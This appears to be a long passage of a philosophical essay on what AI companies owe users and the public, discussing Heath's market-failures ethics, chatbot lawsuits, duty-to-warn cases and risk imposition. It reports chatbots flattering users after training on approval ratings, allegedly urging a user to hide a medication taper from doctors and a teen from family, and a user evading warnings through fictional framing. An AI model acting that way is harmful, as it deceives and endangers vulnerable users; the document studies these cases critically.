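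A defender of Rawls can reply that people need room to live their own lives, and that leaving most of the work of justice to institutions gives them that room. This is probably the best reason for the division of labour, but it hardly applies to companies, which have no lives of their own to lead. Their employees do, but they have time outside work to lead them.

Murphy and Nagel agree more than they first appear to. Nagel thinks that public and private morality both come from more basic principles, which give different results in different circumstances. Both philosophers would therefore ask a company that claims an exemption to explain which circumstance justifies it. Replying "This is business" would not be enough, because the company would still need to explain what about business makes the difference.

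### Which profits competition permits

Joseph Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, gives the most developed answer on behalf of business. His theory, the market failures approach, starts with an example from the subway. Each rider would rather leave his newspaper on the seat than carry it to a bin, but if everyone does this, everyone rides in a mess. A rule against littering makes them all better off. Heath thinks much of everyday morality similarly stops people from pursuing their own interests in ways that leave everyone worse off.

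Suppose two competing petrol stations face each other across a street. If each owner treated the other as he would like to be treated, both would keep their prices high and be better off. But drivers would pay too much, and other people would wrongly infer from the high price that petrol was scarce. It is therefore better for society if the owners undercut each other, and competition law generally forbids them to agree not to. Competition harms the loser, but Heath thinks the benefits to other people outweigh that harm and are the reason for permitting competition at all.

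So the permission covers only ways of winning that produce such benefits. An athlete who trains harder forces her rivals to do the same, which gives spectators better races, but if she takes steroids and her rivals have to follow, they all damage their health. Heath gives the example of Hungarian paprika makers who, in 1994, improved the colour of their product by grinding in old paint, much of it lead-based. Competitors had to do the same to keep their place in the market, and officials eventually had to remove all the country's paprika from the shelves.

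The paprika makers profited from a market failure, a situation where competition does not produce an efficient result. A result is efficient, in Vilfredo Pareto's sense, if nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists can prove that perfectly competitive markets produce efficient results, but the proof assumes, among other things, that buyers know what they are buying, that no costs fall on outsiders, and that no seller is powerful enough to set the price. Heath's central rule is that companies must not exploit situations where these conditions fail.

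Suppose two companies each cut the price of a medical chatbot by a fifth. One now runs its model on fewer chips, while the other has stopped testing whether its model recommends dangerous doses. Hospitals pay the same price either way, but only the first company has become more efficient. The second saves money by shifting risk onto patients, and Heath's theory does not justify its extra profit even if no law requires the tests.

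Heath rejects the common reply that a company has done enough if it obeys the law, which already forbids the worst tactics. He argues that the law is too blunt to forbid every bad practice. Some stay legal because a ban would cost too much to enforce, or because legislators have not yet acted. One of his examples is food advertised as "now fat free" that never contained any fat. Where the rules have gaps, he thinks managers have to restrain themselves. They should obey a regulation even when the fine is cheaper than complying, refuse to exploit loopholes, and not copy a rival's unfair tactics. They also should not lobby against rules that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they opposed compulsory seat belts.

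Heath thinks a company has more moral duties where regulation is missing, while Carr thinks it has fewer. For example, a developer that says "no law requires this test" is giving Carr's answer, while Heath would ask who bears the risk if the developer skips the test.

Heath also thinks companies may be adversarial only in the market, where they can bargain hard with suppliers and customers. Inside the firm, where managers hold power over staff and prices do not coordinate work, he thinks cooperative duties apply. On this view, an AI company may press its chip supplier for a discount, but it may not treat its own safety tester as an opponent.

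### Problems with relying on efficiency

In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) argue that Heath's theory allows serious harm even when markets work perfectly. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves. This outcome may be as efficient as the previous one, so nothing is wrong by Heath's theory. Heath can reply that the state should tax the winners and support people like Ann. But he favours efficiency partly because it avoids disputes over who gets what, and taxing Bob to feed Ann causes such a dispute.

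Real markets also pose a problem of knowledge. The efficient amount of pollution from a factory on a river may not be zero, because the people downstream might prefer cheaper goods and a slightly dirtier river. To find that amount, the factory would have to know what every one of them would accept, which Endörfer and Larue think is far too much to ask of a company. If Heath instead asks only for deals that benefit both sides, he asks too little, since a monopolist's overpriced medicine also benefits a patient who would otherwise go without. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, likewise denies that the approach applies to real conditions.

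These objections weaken Heath's reason for his rules more than the rules themselves. A paprika maker doesn't need to calculate the efficient amount of lead. Endörfer and Larue propose a repair along these lines, in which companies must not discriminate and must not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. An AI developer can follow that rule without knowing society's ideal level of AI risk, but it has to look for serious harms and act on what it finds.

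Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, objects from the other direction that Heath has not shown that competition needs a separate morality, because ordinary morality can already accommodate it. This objection has some merit. Two people who apply for the same job do not wrong each other, and neither needs a special code for applicants. If Baily is right, a company loses even its limited exemption from ordinary morality, but it may still undercut its rivals.

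### Reasons to ask less of a company, and reasons to ask more

Companies that want laxer standards can appeal, with some justification, to competition, their obligations to investors, and their limited knowledge. A company may take a rival's customers by selling something better. Managers owe it to investors to respect the terms on which they invested their savings, though an obligation to one group can't cancel what a company already owes to another. A large organisation may make an honest mistake because the person who spoke for it didn't know what one of its testers had found.

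On the other hand, a company often has far more power than the people it deals with, and it has no children, friendships or old age to protect. It can also redesign itself more easily than a person can. A board can require a second signature on every release from next Monday, while a man with a violent temper may need years to change, if he can change at all. Changing a company's culture takes longer, and a resolution can't do it. The ability to redesign itself particularly undermines a company's plea of ignorance, just as Pettit thinks it undermines the plea that it can't control its staff.

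These considerations do not point the same way for every norm.

A person who breaks a promise to a business partner because her son is in hospital has an excuse that no company could have. Companies also have lawyers, forecasts and time to write conditions into their promises, so they have less excuse for promising too much. But both sides understand some commercial contracts to mean "deliver, or pay compensation", so a supplier that pays the agreed sum instead of delivering has arguably kept its promise. This applies only when both sides share that understanding, so a company can't tell the public it will do something and explain afterwards that it meant the words as a sophisticated buyer would take them.

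What honesty requires of a company depends on what the other side can be expected to know. A company may hide the highest price it would pay and keep trade secrets, just as a person may keep her salary to herself, but it may not tell a hospital that its model passed a test that was never run. Expecting a lie is not the same as consenting to it. In an example Heath borrows from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, a person buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to deceive him about its defects, but that does not entitle the dealer to do it. The standard for a company should be stricter than for a person in one respect. A company can say something false without any of its employees lying, if the press officer sincerely repeats what the engineers know to be out of date. The press officer has made an innocent mistake, but the company should have looked for the fault in how it passes on information.

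A company can least expect lenience when it must accept a loss to avoid harming others. People usually think morality leaves a person some protection against ruin, because she has only one life. Shareholders can spread their savings over many companies, and limited liability means they normally lose no more than they invested. The victims of a dangerous product have no such limit on their losses. Competition is a reason to let rivals lose sales, but not to let bystanders get hurt. Investors can still reasonably ask managers not to sacrifice their money for trivial or imaginary risks.

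When a company does wrong, people can at least ask it to make amends and lasting changes, which Björnsson and Hess count as its equivalent of guilt. Since a company can change its procedures more easily than most people can change their characters, others may expect more of it and be slower to forgive it when it doesn't change. An apology without change is worth less from a company than from a person, because the person may at least feel sorry.

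### Can a company be required to close?

A company might be able to survive only by harming people. Morality sometimes requires even a person to accept death, for example when she could save herself only by killing an innocent stranger for his organs. It would be odd if a company, which does not die in any sense that matters to it, had a stronger right to survive than a person.

Heath accepts something close to this. A company that refuses to exploit market failures may lose, just as an athlete who refuses steroids may. Although his theory was meant to defend profit-seeking, its conclusion is surprisingly severe. According to Endörfer and Larue, he says in his 2014 book that a firm would quickly go out of business if it alone followed his rules, but that it has a duty to follow them anyway.

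The people who depend on a company still matter when deciding whether to close it, but the company's survival has no value of its own. Closing a drug maker might leave patients without medicine, and closing any large employer hurts families who did nothing wrong. These are reasons to close a company slowly, pay what it owes, and sell the useful parts to someone who can run them safely. They can even be reasons not to close it at all, if the company does little harm and its medicine is irreplaceable.

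If Anthropic is right that stopping would leave less careful developers to lead AI development, that is also a reason for it to keep operating. But this belief is very convenient for Anthropic, and any company that holds it ought to be able to say what evidence would change its mind.

### How people judge firms

In *A Person–Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception* (2013), Uriel Haran found that people tended to see an individual's breach of contract as a moral failing and an organisation's breach as more of a business decision. Haran's explanation was that people more readily regarded an individual's contract as a promise.

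That finding suggests people judge companies leniently, but *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, by Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer (2019), suggests the opposite. They described identical unethical acts by either a person or an organisation, and participants judged the organisation to be less ethical. This was partly because participants believed the organisation had caused more harm, even when it hadn't, and they also considered it more blameworthy.

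The type of act may explain the conflict. A company that breaks a contract and pays compensation can seem to be choosing between two prices, while a company that cheats someone can't. This is a guess, and only an experiment that varied both the act and the type of agent could test it properly.

*Corporations Are Cyborgs*, by Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier (2015), reports experiments in which companies provoked anger when they did wrong but little sympathy when they were the victims. Rai and Diermeier attribute this to a belief that companies can plan and decide but cannot feel. If they are right, a company that pleads hardship will get less sympathy than a person would, whether or not its plea is sound.

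These experiments don't establish how strict the standards ought to be. The participants who imagined extra harm were mistaken about the case they were given, though the mistake is natural because companies usually do affect more people. Those who excused a broken contract may have been too lenient, or may have correctly understood how commercial contracts work. People who feel no sympathy for a bankrupt company can easily forget its employees, such as its cleaners. The experiments are more useful as a warning about one's own reactions. Someone who feels that a company's broken pledge is "just business" could imagine that a neighbour had made it.

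### What Anthropic's admission excuses

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have and is used in its training. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems themselves matter morally. The company describes its own strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It says that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science shape what it does. It still takes full responsibility for its actions, and it apologises to any of its models that its mistakes have already harmed or wronged.

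A justification shows that an act was not wrong in the circumstances, while an excuse only reduces the blame for it. Heath thinks that pressure from unscrupulous competitors can sometimes excuse a company's act but never justify it.

The admission is a weak excuse, and Anthropic's acceptance of full responsibility suggests that it isn't meant as one. The company knew about the race when it joined. Nagel observes that a bad institution can bear some of an official's guilt, but that this excuse becomes less plausible the more power and independence the official has. A junior engineer with a mortgage can say that she did not choose the industry she works in, but a leading developer helps shape that industry and adds to the pressure that its rivals cite as their own excuse.

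Immature science is a better excuse, as it was in the dispute over the old pledge, but a company that knows its tests are unreliable has a reason to leave a wider margin of safety. It may be forgiven for misjudging a risk, but not for keeping pace with its competitors when it knows it can't measure that risk well.

Anthropic's bet is an attempt to justify its participation. If taking part really makes the outcome better, and Anthropic can do so without violating anyone's rights, then it may be doing the right thing in a bad situation. The constitution can't establish either condition by describing the situation as bad. But it does say what a better developer in a better world would do differently, so outsiders can hold the company to account by asking whether competition really prevented the more careful choice in each decision or only made it more expensive.

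The document also says that Anthropic must be willing to let go of its commercial success whenever its mission requires it, despite strong incentives not to. The argument about closing a company supports roughly the same standard. If Heath is right about lobbying, a company that blames its environment also has a duty not to oppose sound rules that would relieve competitive pressure, because opposing them would undermine its excuse.

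## What do AI companies owe the people who use their products?

An AI company has directed duties to its users, so it wrongs them in particular if it misleads or endangers them. How much it owes them depends on the reason it has these duties.

### Where the duties come from

Some duties come from agreement. A subscriber pays, the company publishes terms of service, and each owes the other what the terms provide. But the company writes those terms and hardly anybody reads them, so if its duties came only from the contract, it could escape nearly all of them by adding a paragraph to the terms.

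Users also act on what a chatbot tells them. In 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. This was false, and the airline refused the discount. It later suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him, because he had no reason to trust one part of its website less than another.

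Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argued that people owe special duties to anyone whose interests depend heavily on what they do. He thought this dependence explained the duties of parents and doctors better than any agreement could, and he explained promises the same way. If a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday, she doesn't book a taxi, so he can now hurt her by staying at home. On this view, an AI company owes a user more as she comes to rely on it more, whether or not she pays.

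One person's vulnerability to another can't be enough by itself to create an obligation, or a man could acquire a right to a woman's love by falling in love with her. But an AI company also invites people to rely on it, by advertising its model as a tutor or an adviser and deciding how warmly the model talks.

The company also knows much more about its product than its users do. It can put ten thousand medical questions to a model and count the mistakes, while a patient sees one confident answer and can't tell whether it is wrong. Heath's rule against exploiting market failures already forbids a seller to profit from that kind of ignorance.

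An AI company has to take reasonable care, which means looking for the ways its product could foreseeably hurt people and fixing the serious ones. Foreseeable users include children, people who are ill, and people who ignore instructions, because a product with hundreds of millions of users has many of each. A company can take reasonable care and still have a model that makes mistakes, just as a careful doctor may still give a wrong diagnosis.

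An AI company must be honest about what its system is and what it does badly. A notice that the model "can make mistakes" is not honest enough if the company knows that the model often gets drug doses wrong. Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 base their main charge on this duty. They accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

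An AI company must not exploit its users' dependence. Goodin thought a relationship was open to exploitation when one side had more power and could withhold at will something the other needed and couldn't get elsewhere. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night could switch to a rival's product, but the new chatbot would have no record of his past conversations. The company may offer him companionship, but it must not design the product to discourage him from seeing his friends.

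Finally, an AI company has to keep its users' confidences, including when the company is sold. This matters now because Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, entered bankruptcy in October and is looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. People who confided in those characters will not have chosen the company's new owner.

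### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the updated model praised almost anything, including terrible business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had happened (sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree). During training, a model's answers receive scores, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to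 like the model, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

People's ratings show what they enjoy in the moment, which may not be what is good for them. Students may love a tutor who praises every essay, and only discover in the exam that their work was weak. OpenAI seems to have made an honest mistake in relying on such ratings, and it deserves credit for the quick withdrawal and detailed explanation. It would have much less excuse a second time, because it now knows that training on approval can produce a model that flatters users.

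Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many complained that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. A company that has let people come to depend on a product owes them some warning and help before taking it away, even when removing it is right.

### Information fiduciaries

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a legal form for some of these duties in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them, as a client trusts a lawyer. Balkin argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they learn a great deal about people who can't easily check what they do with the information, and they encourage those people to trust them. He concluded that these companies should owe their users duties of care,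 confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. The companies could still make money from data, but not by betraying the trust they had invited.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors already owe fiduciary duties to their company and its shareholders. If a social network makes money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from changing their business model or breaking them up.

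Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders has never included breaking the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it while making money, just as they now have to obey food safety law. This answers the formal objection, and Friedman would have had to accept it. Companies would still be tempted to comply as cheaply as possible, so Khan and Pozen are right that the business model matters. An AI company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing when a subscriber chats until three in the morning, while one that sells advertising may profit from the longer chat. But heavy users are probably also more likely to renew, so a subscription reduces the conflict of interest without ending it.

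A chatbot that gives advice fits Balkin's comparison better than a social network does, because people consult it as they would a professional. But Balkin was mainly concerned with what companies do with people's data, and a chatbot can give deadly advice without misusing any data. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports on the death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a daily schedule for coming off her medication in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Her neurologist said that such advice would have been malpractice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that the model was an older one it had since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

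Such a disclaimer would be a good answer if the model had declined to write the schedule and referred her to her neurologist, but it is a poor one if, as her parents allege, the model did a doctor's work in detail. A student may use the same chatbot to correct her French and to discuss her medication, so the standard of care has to depend on what the user is relying on it for at the time.

### What the courts have decided so far

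Lawyers for injured users have brought most of their claims under product liability law. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for injuries caused by its defective product even if the maker took reasonable care, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that it didn't. Neither of the two best-known chatbot cases has produced a finding that the company did wrong.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that Sewell had formed a deep relationship with the company's bots and withdrawn from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them. Google had said it played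 no part in designing or managing the models (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

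The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes a court filing describing a "mediated settlement in principle", which still needed final documents and court approval. The companies did not disclose the terms. The case established that a claim like Garcia's can get past a first challenge, but it did not establish that Character.AI caused Sewell's death, because a settlement is not an admission.

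Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide in April, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The lawyers argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to all foreseeable users, and that GPT-4o was defective under both of California's tests because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits.

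On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That November, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, had got round its warnings by pretending to write about a character, and had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

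The last of these points is a weak moral defence, because a term forbidding people in crisis to discuss suicide won't stop them doing so. The 100 referrals are better evidence of care, but if the figure is right, they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected possible danger while the conversations continued. It is hard to say what the system should have done next. The complaint cites a May 2024 OpenAI instruction for the model to give such users a space to feel heard, while the Raines' lawyers want it to refuse and end the conversation. A refusal might leave someone alone at the worst moment. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a middle course, in which the chatbot immediately says that it is not human and can't provide the support the person needs, and directs them to people who can.

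If the user is a child, the company might also tell the parents. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that a couple say ChatGPT knew their son's age and that, 23 days before he died, he asked it about ending his life, but nobody alerted them. Telling parents will sometimes be dangerous, for instance when a child is afraid of them, and children who expect their parents to be told may stop asking for help. These risks are a reason to have a trained person decide whether to tell the parents, but they hardly justify having nobody decide.

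An order filed on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine with similar suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12 in all. As of December 2026, no verdict in Raine has been reported. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but he decided only whether it could run alongside a similar suit in a state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

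OpenAI disputes that the law of defective products applies. In another case it has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). A recent ruling about social media may help the families. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that in June a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child, regardless of the content on it. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, since the company's design choices produce the words.

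### Rules for a model as promises to users

Many people use a model through another business, such as a bank that pays to put the model on its website. The bank can give the model instructions that its customers never see, so the customers may need protection from the bank.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that businesses that deploy Claude may restrict how it helps users but may not turn it against them. If a bank deploys Claude, for example, Claude should tell a customer what it can't help with so that she can look elsewhere, whatever the bank's instructions. It should also give her basic safety information if a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI if she sincerely asks. It should refuse to manipulate her against her interests or to help collect her data illegally.

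OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the business, then the user's. A business can therefore change many of the model's default behaviours but can't override the rules at the top. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to being open about the important rules its models follow. These commitments cover its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow them. Anthropic's protections are more useful to the bank's customer because they are meant to apply wherever she uses Claude.

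A rule for Claude isn't obviously a promise by Anthropic. If a hospital's manual tells nurses to wash their hands and one forgets, the patient has suffered from a mistake, but not necessarily from a broken promise. Nobody can yet train a model to follow a set of written rules perfectly, and OpenAI admits in its Model Spec that the models people use don't fully follow it.

Publishing rules for Claude's behavior changes what Anthropic owes its users. Users who read that Claude won't deny being an AI can reasonably assume that Anthropic is trying to make this true, tests whether it is, and won't secretly train a general-access model to do the opposite. If Anthropic discovers that Claude regularly breaks the rule, it should fix the problem or tell people. This amounts to a promise about Anthropic's efforts and honesty, which it can keep even when Claude breaks the rule.

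In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the Raines' lawyers cite successive versions of the Model Spec as evidence that the company deliberately weakened its protections for people at risk of suicide. Using the document this way is fair, since a written rule is good evidence of what a company chose. But it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules, which would leave users worse off.

### When a user seems dangerous to others

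In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. It closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' further, unproven claims that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, that the company's leaders overruled it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. OpenAI says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the company said the case had not met its threshold of a "credible and imminent"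 threat, and that respect for the user's privacy supported the decision not to alert the police. Altman later apologised for not alerting them.

Therapists have faced the problem of when to break a patient's confidence to protect someone else for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a victim they could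 reasonably identify.

One of the judges objected that patients would stop confiding, and that therapists would have some of them locked up needlessly. Griffin Edwards (2014) found some evidence for a version of this worry. He compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided the subject. This is only one statistical study of a rare event, but it gives good reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

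A chatbot company knows its users less well than a therapist knows a patient, and it has far more users than a therapist has patients. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 100,000 harmless people, including novelists and teenagers who make dark jokes. Sending all the flagged names to the police would seriously wrong these people, and the police could do little with the list.

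This argument strongly supports having people review what the software flags, but only weakly supports staying silent afterwards. If trained reviewers did judge Van Rootselaar a credible danger, OpenAI was in much the same position as a therapist, though it had promised less secrecy than a therapist does. Its privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, so calling the police would not have broken that promise.

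A company should therefore break confidentiality when a trained reviewer finds a serious and credible threat to someone's life. It should tell users this in advance, and disclose only what the police need. Imminence seems the wrong test for a company that can't see what a user is doing between conversations. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so it probably wasn't imminent in June, but there was plenty of time to prevent it. Closing an account also removes the company's best source of information about the person who used it.

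The legal duty is much less certain. OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). British Columbia argues in its own lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the deaths at Tumbler Ridge (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have prevented them, but the police also received a call about Poddar before he killed Tarasoff, and the California court still let her parents sue his therapists.

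## What do AI companies owe people who never agreed to the risk?

An AI company can endanger people who have never used its products, accepted its terms or received anything from it. Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm "risk imposition", whether or not the harm occurs. People impose risks constantly, by driving to work or frying chips in a block of flats, so the hard question is which risks they may impose on one another, and on what terms.

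### Why counting expected deaths isn't enough

Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends the repairman and 10 if she releases the gas. Hansson thinks she may still reasonably refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If he volunteers, much of that objection disappears, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

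The calculation also ignores who gets the benefits. A polluting factory may make a whole country slightly richer while the people next door bear all the health risk. If the country is big enough, the total benefit exceeds the harm however ill the neighbours become.

Minimising expected deaths works well for road safety because there are so many accidents that chance variations average out, so reducing expected deaths also reduces actual deaths. Hansson points out that this averaging doesn't happen with a nuclear war. Expected deaths may still matter for a unique catastrophe, but the usual reason for relying on them doesn't apply.

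A right not to be exposed to any risk would avoid these problems, but it would also forbid driving. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them, and he found no principled cut-off. Requiring everyone's consent is no better, since neighbours could veto each other's cars and coal fires. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that some risks need the exposed person's consent and others do not, which is surely right but does not settle which risks need it.

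Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when it can be overridden. He proposes that a person may be exposed only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Similarly, people who live near different factories may each bear the risks of one and use the products of the other. The requirement that the system be equitable rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work for a life barely better than having no society at all. On this view, an AI developer has to justify the risk to each person, including a farmer in Malawi who may never use a chatbot, and can't just show that total benefits exceed total risks.

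### Objections that nobody can add up

Contractualism, the theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires that actions be justifiable to each person. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together, so ten million people can't demand that one person die to spare each of them a slight discomfort.

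Contractualists disagree about how strongly someone can object to a mere risk of harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Ex ante contractualists assess objections before anyone is hurt. Jeb's risk is tiny, so his objection is weak and the flights may continue. Ex post contractualists consider the objection of whoever will be hit, since someone almost certainly will be. That person's objection to losing an arm is much stronger than a traveller's objection to missing a holiday, so ex post contractualists seem to have to ban air travel and many other ordinary activities. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, still recommends the ex post approach, because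 the ex ante view has consequences that most contractualists would find very hard to accept.

Another contractualist, Rahul Kumar, would permit the flights if the airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer replies that an ex ante contractualist can't explain why Jeb should get full compensation. If Jeb's objection before the accident had only a millionth of the weight of losing an arm, it supports only a millionth of the payment.

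Neither version works well for a risk to everyone. Suppose that releasing a model would give every person a one in 10,000 chance of death, but would also give a dying patient a 50% chance of a cure. On the ex ante view, the patient has a far stronger claim than any other individual, and the weaker objections of eight billion people can't be added together to outweigh it. The ex post view ought to be stricter, but Endörfer gives a harm its full weight only when somebody will almost certainly suffer it. Debris meets that condition because it will almost certainly hit somebody, but extinction doesn't because it probably won't happen. A theory meant to stop the majority from sacrificing an individual may therefore let a developer risk everyone's life. That seems to be a gap in the theory rather than a justification for taking the risk. Compensation can't fill the gap, because nobody would be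 left to pay or receive it after an extinction.

### The taxi driver and the developer

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

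Not knowing the probability is a reason for caution. Hansson gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and is sure it is empty, yet still won't let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. But the probability might be so low, such as one in 10<sup>30</sup>, that Häggström himself would ignore it. Ignorance is therefore a clearer reason for a duty to investigate the risk than for a duty never to release anything. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, which is fair because they create the risk and hold most of the evidence about it.

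Humanity survived the release of GPT-5, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was right to release it. Häggström makes the same point about the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for further work on the question, and the test went ahead regardless. It later turned out that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

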